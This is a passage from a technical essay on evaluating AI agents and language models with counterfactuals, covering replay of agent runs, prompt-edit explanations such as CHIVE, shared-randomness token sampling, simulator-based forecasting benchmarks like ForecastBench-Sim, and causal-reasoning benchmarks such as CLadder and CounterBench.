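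In one set of replays, the researchers used the settings they could reconstruct from the collection, including the seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random numbers). In another set, they also reset the random numbers before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original in each set.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset each time |
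|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

The large gap in the first row mostly comes from one kind of text. In 25 runs under the declared settings, the first mismatch was in a message about when a login would expire. Liu and Lu let the remaining code run anyway, and 24 of the 25 runs ended with the right database changes and test results, while the other never finished. But it isn't always safe to ignore such messages, because a live agent reads them and might react, whereas recorded code does the same thing whatever the screen displays.

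A replay can also pass every check and still be incomplete. A program's random numbers are in effect a long fixed list, and the program tracks its position in that list. Two copies of the program with the same data but different positions look identical until one of them draws a random number.

Liu and Lu found a run whose two replays matched in printed output, database contents and test results, but were at different places in the list. They then had both replays send a password-reset code to the same email address. Both reported success in the same words but stored different codes. When Liu and Lu gave both replays the same place in the list, the codes matched.

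Either reset code would have worked, so that difference was harmless, but another difference in the same run was not. The run contained 20 logins, each producing a token, a string of characters that proves the user has logged in. Part of the token depended on a random number. With the random numbers reset each time, all 20 tokens were the same, whereas under the declared settings they were all different. The run printed only the first token, so the printed output matched. The researchers added code that logged out of the latest session and then used the first token to create a playlist. This worked with different tokens but failed with identical ones, because logging out had cancelled the first token too.

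Comparing copies with each other doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of another simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong place in the list of random numbers. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving and restoring the right place removed every difference. The final grade was the same in every case because the program controlling the actions retried until it succeeded. Checking only final grades would therefore have missed the error.

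Averaging more replays can reduce random noise, but it generally can't remove a systematic error. If every replay starts from the same wrong state, averaging makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replay results to train software-engineering agents, tested averaging on replays with deliberately added noise. Averaging two replays instead of using one raised the trained agent's success rate by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

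Exact replay may be impossible when a language model runs on another company's servers. Shah explains that answers can vary even when the user turns off random sampling, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated calls to one such model with the same text and seed, none of the four comparisons matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending one request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies each contained a different program, and 18 of the 50 replies were correct.

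### What would have changed a model's answer

Replay also works on a single answer from a language model. An evaluator can change one part of the prompt, ask again and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in a system called CHIVE, described in *Would This Change Your Answer?*

In one of its cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma mistakenly treated the input called "max" as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma seems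 to have relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

To find such cases, CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations. Another model looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Each edit gives a claim that can be graded, such as "renaming the inputs would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points".

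Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. They leave out everything in between, where chance could easily decide the label. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, the standard error of the change can be as high as 13 points. The test therefore contains no edits with moderate effects, which are probably the hardest to judge. They also remove claims about vague causes and edits that change several things at once.

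We can test an explanation of a model's behavior by checking whether it helps somebody predict what the model would do with a different input. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. "Gemma was misled by the names" passes in this case, because it lets a reader correctly predict that renaming the inputs will prevent the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to test three interpretability tools, which are meant to describe what a model represents internally. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that each claim about Gemma was true, with or without a tool. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without a tool and 0.808 to 0.812 with one.

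The tools often mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never said that one caused the other. For the tool that describes internal activity in plain English, the researchers found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. The tools could only read Gemma's internal activity. If they had been able to change the prompt, they could have tested for the cause directly by rerunning Gemma.

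Training on the measured outcomes worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B (about 37,000 claims) and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B (about 40,000), each on claims about its own behaviour. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

The training also helped with a kind of question it had not included. Users described a personal conflict and gave their own opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model had to judge whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model always answered no before training, and afterward it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

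These gains seem to come from learning which kinds of edit tend to matter, rather than from introspection. Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

It is harder to train a model to give explanations that predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain themselves in their own words, with mixed results. Some explanations misled strong models by confidently predicting changes that did not occur. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when its written reasoning helped a second model predict its answers to altered questions. The second model's accuracy rose by 35 points when the alteration removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more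 varied alterations.

### Fresh randomness and the same randomness

ReplayRCA and CHIVE both use new random numbers in every rerun. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that restoring a state and continuing with fresh randomness reproduces the distribution of what could follow. Such reruns therefore answer an interventional question about what usually happens from this state if the agent takes a given action. To learn what would have happened in the original run, an evaluator also has to reuse that run's random numbers.

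Suppose a tool fails at random on one call in ten, and one such failure ruined a run. A diagnoser suggests using another tool, which also fails one time in ten. With fresh randomness, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with either tool, so the suggestion scores zero, even though the other tool might have worked in the original run.

The bounds for drug trials apply here too. Let p0 be the success rate with the original action and p1 the rate with the replacement, both from a large number of reruns with fresh randomness. Given that the original run failed, the chance that the replacement would have saved it is

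at least max(0, (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)) and at most min(1, p1/(1 − p0)).

| Case | p0 | p1 | Chance that the replacement would have saved the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally unreliable tools | 90% | 90% | 0–100% |
| An agent that often fails | 50% | 70% | 40–100% |
| A failure that nearly always recurs | 5% | 56% | 54–59% |

The last row uses rates close to Grok 4.7's averages in ReplayRCA. The range is narrow because the original action almost always leads to failure, so luck played little part in the original run. Canale and Soulis selected failures that recurred, which made the two questions nearly the same. The range is also narrow for Gemma's mistake. If the measured rates are exact, a response that contained the mistake would have avoided it with the renamed inputs at least 25 times out of 26 (96%). When a failure was mostly bad luck, fresh reruns reveal very little about that particular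 run.

Using the same random numbers also makes average effects easier to estimate. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulated wildfire that eight agents try to contain. The simulator can return to any moment and try a different action while the fire spreads according to the same random numbers. Suppose bad luck adds 20 burned cells to both runs. Subtracting one run's burned cells from the other's removes those 20 and leaves the effect of the action. With separate random numbers, the average difference would be the same, but estimating it would take many more runs.

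Moghaddasi used these reruns to grade four critics, models that forecast the team's result for each action an agent could take. Their forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in results, but the effects they predicted for single actions were 9 to 42 times larger than those measured by replay. Most of the variation came from the fire, so a critic could forecast the result well without accurately estimating how much one agent's action mattered. The critics' training data also included only the result of the action taken at each moment. Even 256 reruns per action, which Moghaddasi tried for one critic, were too few to rank an agent's 20 possible actions.

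### Holding a language model's randomness fixed

It is fairly clear what having the same luck means in the wildfire, but less clear for a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one using random numbers. Two samplers can match in how often they pick each token and still lead to different answers about what the model would have written if one thing had been changed.

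Suppose an agent's next token can be "refund", "email" or "wait". With the original prompt, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the sampler picks "email". With an edited prompt, they are 20%, 40% and 40%. What would the agent have written if the prompt had been edited but the sampler's random numbers had been the same?

Inverse transform sampling lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a single random number.

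| Token | Original prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |
| email | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| wait | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

The sampler picked "email", so the random number was between 0.6 and 0.8. With the edited prompt, every number in that range gives "wait".

Another sampler, called Gumbel-max, draws a separate random number for each token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The edit doubles the probabilities of "email" and "wait", which raises their totals by the same amount, and it lowers the total for "refund". "Email" had the highest total before the edit, so it still does, and the answer is "email".

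Both samplers give exactly the right probabilities for each prompt, so no one could tell from any record of the model's outputs which answer is correct. This is the relabeling problem that Balestriero and colleagues described for world models. An operator who knows which sampler the software used, and has saved its random numbers, can rerun it exactly. But the answer then depends on the choice of sampler, an engineering detail that doesn't affect how often the model produces any given output.

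Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, chose Gumbel-max because it tends to keep the original token. It switches to another token only if the edit has raised that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story departed from the original after a few words. Reusing the original random numbers kept it the same for longer, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra ended the story alone. In tests on 2,000 questions, reusing the numbers gave text closer to the original than drawing fresh ones did. The effect was smaller with inverse transform sampling.

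Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random-number generator at every token because reusing only the seed would not have been enough. If an edit changes the number of tokens, every later token can get random numbers that belonged to a different one. When nobody has saved the states, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring from the text random numbers that could have produced it, assuming a Gumbel-max sampler. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the same kind of sampler to the question of what an agent would have done if its user had worded a request differently.

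Matching tokens by position makes less sense as two runs diverge, which is one reason Shah left shared randomness for later work. It can also preserve the number of the chosen option instead of the behavior behind the choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion and option 2 is to face the animal. Holding the token's randomness fixed makes option 2 more likely, so the agent becomes more likely to face the lion even though its original choice was cautious.

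Pona and colleagues instead classify the original choice by its meaning, such as "cautious", and carry that over to the new scene. This makes the agent more likely to choose one of the cautious options. The result seems more sensible, but it depends on someone deciding that caution is what matters. Another person could have classified hiding as "staying put", which might favour a different option. As with the dose of Lipitor that Juanita might have taken, the evaluator has to choose what to hold fixed, because rerunning the agent can't determine what that should be.

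## Forking a strategy game to score what-if forecasts

Replay works for software agents, but nobody can restore a country to an earlier state. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American conservatives said that Ronald Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said that the Soviet economy was failing anyway. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* (Tetlock and Labenz), the psychologist points out that both claims depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election.

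Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty when they ask which methods would have prevented a past failure. Agencies turn the answers into guidance, but according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly any research had measured how often such answers were right. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started the FOCUS programme to fill this gap. IARPA says the programme used complex simulations, because real history cannot be rerun, and had hundreds of people predict the outcomes.

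One simulation was the strategy game Civilization 5. Tetlock, who took part in FOCUS, says IARPA chose it because its events depend on chance and on what happened earlier, as they do in real history. Teams had to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war.

Few results are public. IARPA says the programme made analysts better at learning from the past, but its summary gives no figures. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes teams of three that each worked on one of five other simulations, including the board game Stratego. Each team spent 12 hours answering 18 questions. Members studied the original timeline, listed at least five causes of the outcome, made a forecast and revised it after discussion.

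Widmer and colleagues compared a plain average of the members' forecasts with ten other ways of combining them. The best method included each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final one, and it lowered the error by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the original timeline raised the error by 0.0019. This might mean that people who are good at judging what did happen are not especially good at judging what would have happened, but differences this small could easily be chance. All the teams followed the same procedure, so the comparison can't show whether the procedure helped.

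### Copying a saved game and changing one thing

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The benchmark, released in June, uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Five computer-run civilizations build cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. The software saves the game at turn 60 and produces a report of about 300 lines, with six maps. The report shows, for example, that one civilization, the Komi, has 19 cities and 261 gold. A forecaster reads the report and estimates the chance that the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

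To score a what-if forecast, the software copies the saved game, changes one thing and lets the computer players continue. Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The forecaster learns of the change but sees nothing that happens after turn 60. The score depends on what happens in the altered copy.

The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast is about what will happen if the game simply continues. A forecast conditional on an observation is about what happens in the continuations where an event occurs by itself. A forecast conditional on an intervention is about what happens when someone changes the saved game.

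Suppose the software continues one saved game 1,000 times, and the Komi become a republic by themselves in 200 of the continuations, usually after winning their early wars.

| What the forecaster learns | Continuations that count | Chance that the Komi become rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 1,000 | 46% |
| The Komi became a republic by themselves | 200 | 70% |
| Somebody made the Komi a republic at turn 60 | 1,000 altered copies | 50% |

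The 70% is much higher than the 50% because early victories make the Komi both richer and more likely to become a republic. This confounding occurs even though every continuation starts from the same state. A model that answered 70% when asked about the imposed republic would be treating a sign of success as a cause of it.

These are interventional questions, even when they concern one particular game. In FOCUS, participants knew how the original game had gone and could use it as evidence. If the Komi lost a war at turn 100, for example, their neighbours were probably strong, which would matter in the altered game too. To score such an answer properly, the evaluator would also have to decide which later chance events to hold fixed, as with the replays of software agents.

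### Better forecasts with the change, and one that got worse

Lee and colleagues measured how much telling a model about the change improved its forecast. They scored the original and revised forecasts against the same outcome in the altered game and took the difference. The revised forecasts scored better on average for all nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

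That does not show that the models estimated the size of the effect correctly. Suppose the Komi have a 60% chance of reaching 25 cities whether or not they become a republic. A model's forecast is 30% at first and 45% once it is told about the republic. Its expected squared error falls by 0.3² − 0.15² = 0.0675, which is more than any of the average gains above. Yet the model has predicted an effect of 15 percentage points when the true effect is zero. The error falls because the first forecast was too low.

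A further test checked whether conditional wording alone changes a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. The wording therefore did not noticeably affect its overall accuracy, although individual forecasts could have moved in both directions. With the real change to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change. That seems right, but its score of 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%, so the test provides no evidence that it responded correctly. Opus 4.5 was not among the nine models with positive gains, so the two results don't contradict each other. The gains were also calculated from two forecasts of the same altered game, whereas the control compares scores under different conditions,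 and the altered games may have been harder to forecast.

Unconditional forecasts were less accurate for later turns. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for turn 90, 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270, so for the two later turns they did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. For numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization would have, the models gave a range of likely values. The error, roughly the distance between that range and the result, was 4.8 times as large for turn 270 as for turn 90.

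The models' poor forecasts don't come mainly from misreading the report, since all nine had Brier scores below 0.032 when asked about turn 60 itself. People also found the forecasting hard. Ten volunteers answered 24 numerical questions, and their averaged forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from giving every answer range the same probability.

### One continuation or a thousand

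The June benchmark scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck added to the error, as it does when a forecast is scored against a trial's published estimate. If *f* is the forecast and *q* the true chance of the event, the expected Brier score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

For an event with a 50% chance, the second term is 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster would score 0.25 on average. A poor score could mean that the models were bad at forecasting or that the games were unpredictable.

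Asking thousands of questions only partly solves this. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions came from 11 games, or more than 400 per game, so one surprising war could change the answers to many questions at once.

Luck is a bigger problem for measuring effects. Suppose giving the Komi 500 gold raises their chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%. If the software continues each version once, with separate random numbers, the two results will be the same 50% of the time, and the gold will appear to have made the Komi lose 20% of the time. With 1,000 continuations of each version, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

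Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) made this change in November in a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran 1,000 continuations from each saved state and scored forecasts against the share of continuations in which the event occurred. That removes the second term, so a perfect forecast scores zero. A score of zero may still be unattainable, because the continuations start from the complete saved state while the forecaster sees only a report.

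The November version tests 24 models on three simulators. In Freeciv, it covers conditions that arise on their own. A model makes a forecast, learns one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that two civilizations went to war, and forecasts again. When the fact mattered, the models usually revised in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. On average, their error was slightly higher after they learned the fact.

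Most of the models' error was present before they revised their forecasts. Their mean squared error after learning the fact was 0.119, a typical miss of about 34 percentage points. Someone who knew the true unconditional chance and ignored the fact would have had an error of 0.015. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, which may have made their forecasts worse, although a small check with more reasoning on other Freeciv questions gave mixed results.

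### Vaccinating a simulated town

The test of imposed changes moved to Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease from person to person. Each simulated town has 5,000 people. The model gets a report that covers the disease, the number of infections up to day 20, and a vaccine that a given share of the town will receive on day 21. The vaccine cuts the risk of infection from each exposure by 95%. The model has to forecast how many people will become infected after day 20.

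The table gives the median number of new infections by day 60 in two of the four towns. If nobody were immune, an infected person would infect about 1.8 others in the slow epidemic and 3.9 in the fast one.

| Share of the town vaccinated | New infections, slow epidemic | New infections, fast epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,824 | 866 |
| 25% | 1,383 | 656 |
| 50% | 494 | 450 |
| 90% | 55 | 139 |

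Vaccinating half the town prevents about 2,330 infections in the slow epidemic but only about 420 in the fast one, where 3,994 people had already caught the disease by day 20. A forecaster who knows only that vaccines work cannot get both answers right. The average effect across many towns would also be a poor estimate for either epidemic.

Models that score better on general tests of capability also tended to do better here. Of the 23 models with complete answers, 22 forecast the vaccine scenario better than they would have by repeating their no-vaccine forecasts. This is a low bar because the vaccine prevents so many infections. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a calculation that applied standard epidemic equations to numbers from the report alone, so the report contained the information needed for better forecasts.

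The vaccination score has the same weakness as the gains in June. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate skill at forecasting the vaccine's effect. They have 1,000 continuations with and without the vaccine, so an evaluator could also score the difference between a model's two forecasts.

### A correlation of 0.43 with real forecasting

The June study compared the ranking of 30 models on its Freeciv questions with their ranking on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real future events. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. It was 0.63 for questions about turn 90 and 0.17 for questions about turn 210.

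This is evidence that the game measures something relevant to forecasting outside it. But the 0.43 covers only unconditional questions. A model could do well on those by noticing that the Komi have been founding cities steadily and assuming they will continue, without knowing what a republic or 500 gold would change.

General ability could also account for much of the agreement, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests. In June, the Freeciv ranking correlated at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In November, the overall ranking correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with two real-world forecasting tests but at only 0.37 with a third, ForecastBench. None of these three correlations was clearly different from zero after adjusting for the capabilities index.

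The November paper also found a correlation of 0.45 between the vaccination scores alone and ForecastBench scores, but with only 17 models the 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.88. Even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about causal skill, because ForecastBench does not score forecasts against the results of imposed changes. A better comparison would look at how the same models rank at forecasting effects in simulators and in new randomized trials, such as those Vivalt collected.

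Even a strong correlation in that comparison would not show that practising in a simulator improves real-world forecasts. Tetlock calls the assumption that it does a "leap of faith". In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he says training in one subject transfers only modestly to others and advises people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about.

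### When a simulator can stand in for the world

Running a simulator gives the true answer to a counterfactual question about the simulated world. How useful that answer is to a government depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real world in the relevant respects. Lee and colleagues note that Freeciv is simplified, that its rules are fixed and that its computer players, unlike human rivals, do not adapt. They also describe their two interventions as a demonstration. The effects of a republic in Freeciv follow from advantages and penalties that the game's designers chose, so a model that forecasts them well may have learned only how the game works.

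The November study found signs of this in Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity. The researchers gave the models 206 statements about how the program works and asked them to mark each one true, false or unknown. Models that did better on this quiz also made better forecasts for the simulated cities, with a correlation of 0.81 on questions whose answers were neither very likely nor very unlikely. The correlation was still 0.59 after adjustment for general capability. Some models confused the game with its sequels. Of the statements about features that exist only in later versions, GPT-5 Mini marked 60% as true.

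An evaluator can partly check a simulator's relevance by looking for the same errors in real data. In Freeciv, the models tended to set the upper ends of their ranges too low. Results should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in forecasts 150 turns ahead. In forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in American states, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks. The measles figure may be inflated, because the researchers selected large outbreaks and started the forecasts before the peak. A shared error in forecasting growth also does not show that effects in the game resemble effects in the world.

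Good engineering isn't enough either. Naugle's *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* describes Ground Truth, an American defence research programme that tried out social-science methods on simulations with known causal structures. The presentation *DARPA Ground Truth* explains how evaluators tested the simulations themselves, including by comparing the code with the causal diagram it was supposed to implement and checking that the simulation produced non-trivial results by itself. These tests make sense for a programme that needs a reliable answer key, but a simulated society could pass them without resembling any real one.

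Reproducing past data is also too weak a test, since the matching and mirrored models fit the same records but predict different effects of the drug on each patient. If the data come from ordinary life instead of a trial, two simulators can match all the records and still predict different average effects. A stronger test is whether the simulator can predict the effect of a real intervention whose results weren't used to build it.

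Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a model's predictions against a randomized experiment in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). The Mexican government had introduced payments to poor families whose children attended school, and had chosen at random which villages would receive them first. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children, using no data from after the payments began. They then simulated the payments, and the predicted effects tracked those in the experiment.

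The model could do this because sending a child to school already cost the family the wages the child could have earned. Those wages varied, so the data contained evidence of how families respond when school costs more or less. A payment for attendance works much like a lower wage for child labour. A simulator has no comparable basis for predicting the effect of something unlike anything in its data.

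Todd and Wolpin also used the model to search for a better payment schedule and found one that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment had tested only the actual schedule, so being able to compare alternatives is a good reason to build such a simulator. The experiment makes the prediction more credible because both schedules work by paying families to keep children in school. It would lend much less support to the model's predictions about better teachers or a new curriculum.

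## Grading answers against an assumed causal model

Todd and Wolpin could calculate the effect of a payment nobody had tried because they had written down how families make decisions. An evaluator can do the same on a smaller scale with the equations of a structural causal model, which give a definite answer to any counterfactual question about their variables. That answer can serve as the answer key. The calculation is exact and takes little computing, but somebody has to choose the equations.

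### Three steps to a definite answer

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through an example with three variables. Suppose these are a pupil's weekly hours of tutoring, weekly hours of homework and test score, each measured from the class average. The equations are

tutoring = A

homework = tutoring + B

score = tutoring + homework + C,

where A, B and C are independent background factors that average zero. One pupil had 1 more hour of tutoring than average, did 2 more hours of homework and scored 2 points above average. What would the pupil have scored with 3 extra hours of homework?

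1. Infer the background factors from what happened. A is 1, B is 2 − 1 = 1, and C is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.
2. Change the action. Replace the equation for homework with "homework = 3" and leave the other two alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. The score is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Researchers call these steps abduction, action and prediction. The first step makes the answer specific to this pupil. A classmate with the same hours who scored 4 would have a C of 1, and the answer for that classmate would be 5.

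Other questions about the same equations have different answers. If the school made every pupil do 3 extra hours of homework, the average score would be 3, with individual scores spread around it. Pupils who choose to do 3 extra hours average 4.5, because they also tend to have more tutoring. A system that predicted an average of 4.5 if the homework were compulsory would be ignoring this confounding.

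In this example the facts reveal the background factors exactly. When the facts only narrow them down, the first step gives each remaining possibility a probability, and the answer is a probability too.

### CLadder

*CLADDER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,112 yes-or-no questions for language models, generated from causal models. For each question, software picks a causal graph (a diagram showing which variables affect which), a type of question and some probabilities. A causal inference engine then derives the right formula and calculates the answer, and templates turn everything into English. Some questions are about familiar subjects such as vaccines, while others use odd pairings or invented words such as "zory" and "qixy", so that a language model cannot rely on what it learned about the subject in training.

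In the example that introduces the benchmark, half the population is vulnerable to a disease. Vulnerability affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and vaccination also affects whether they die. The question gives these death rates:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 4% | 7% |
| Other people | 1% | 5.8% |
| Everyone | 5% | 4.5% |

Does vaccination make death more likely? The last row suggests that it does. But vulnerability confounds that comparison, so the engine compares people within each group and weights the groups by size:

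0.5 × (4 − 7) + 0.5 × (1 − 5.8) = −3.9 percentage points.

The correct answer is no. The last row is impossible, because the overall rate must be between 1% and 4% for vaccinated people and between 5.8% and 7% for unvaccinated people. The engine's formula doesn't use that row, so the error doesn't change the answer.

CLadder labels 3,792 of its questions as counterfactual, but three of the four types with that label are about averages over groups, such as the effect of a treatment on the people who received it. Only the fourth type asks whether an outcome would have occurred if one event had been different.

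In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly, or 70% with a prompt that led it through the engine's steps. Guessing gives about 50%, and an expert who tried 50 of the questions got 82% right. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same software and found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90%, so CLadder is close to solved if judged by scores alone.

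However, those scores may reflect little causal reasoning. In the vaccination question, comparing the first two death rates, 4% and 7%, is enough to get the right answer. Clarke and colleagues found that a similar shortcut works almost perfectly for CLadder's questions about average effects, including some that list seven probabilities. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% of all the questions right using only surface features of the text. It got every question right in one category, where the correct answer is always no.

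Language models can learn these patterns too. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 52% before training on CLadder questions and over 94% after training on 16,000 of them. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Another possible reason that removing the graph had little effect is that it can often be inferred from the remaining numbers. For example, a statistician who saw death rates listed separately for vulnerable people would probably guess that vulnerability was a confounder. Under either explanation, a model can score above 90% without using the premises that are supposed to determine the answer.

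### CounterBench and CoBe

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the probabilities. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions describe chains of five to nine events with invented names. In a basic question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and the task is to say whether Y would occur without X. Harder questions change two events, add an observation or include a common cause.

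If each event happens exactly when its cause does, the answer to the basic question is no. But if V1 could also happen for some other reason, Y might still occur. The question has a definite answer only because the benchmark's equations exclude other causes.

The table shows the percentage of questions that three models from 2024 answered correctly with different prompts.

| Model | Question alone | CLadder's step-by-step prompt | CounterBench's step-by-step prompt |
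|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |

The last prompt has the model go through abduction, action and prediction, work out one event at a time, and then check every value against the rules. With this prompt, even these old models came close to solving the benchmark. Yet Clarke and colleagues report that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench. This is good evidence that success on CLadder does not transfer to similar problems. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot do the reasoning, because the prompt mattered so much for GPT-4o.

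CoBe (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is further from being solved. It consists of 2,377 very short stories, each with a request to rewrite the story as if one thing had been different. In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro said the sky would have been clear.

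A rewrite passes only if it changes everything the new event would have affected, keeps everything else and uses words such as "because" and "despite" correctly. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller model, scored nearly as high at 48.5%. These scores would be close to chance on a yes-or-no test, but here they are far above it because a random rewrite would almost always fail.

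The grading may be too strict. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the rewrites, and Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three human experts on 100 of them. Their figures imply that a majority of the experts accepted 67 of the 100, while Claude accepted 48. They attribute the difference partly to the experts missing points of subject knowledge and grammar. However, the experts were unanimous on only 65 of the rewrites.

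### Two causal models with opposite answers

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions supply both the causal graph and the numbers needed for the answer. To grade an answer about a real patient this way, an evaluator has to choose the equations, because none are given.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* shows how much can depend on the choice. In its invented trial, patients receive random doses of a drug, and the researchers record a health score. The average score is 7.82 at a dose of 4 and 9.75 at a dose of 6. Individual scores vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two causal models fit these results:

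- In the "stable" model, a patient's score is the average for the dose plus a background factor U.
- In the "reversing" model, the score is the average plus U for doses below 5 and the average minus U for doses above 5.

U is as likely to be positive as negative, so adding it and subtracting it produce the same spread of scores. No trial that gives each patient one dose can distinguish adding U from subtracting it, just as no such trial can distinguish the matching and mirrored models.

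Suppose Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 9, and an AI system is asked whether she would have scored higher with a dose of 6. Under both models, U is 9 − 7.82 = 1.18. The stable model gives 9.75 + 1.18 = 10.93, so the answer is yes. The reversing model gives 9.75 − 1.18 = 8.57, so the answer is no. If the system answers yes, an evaluator who chose the stable model gives it full marks, and one who chose the reversing model gives it none.

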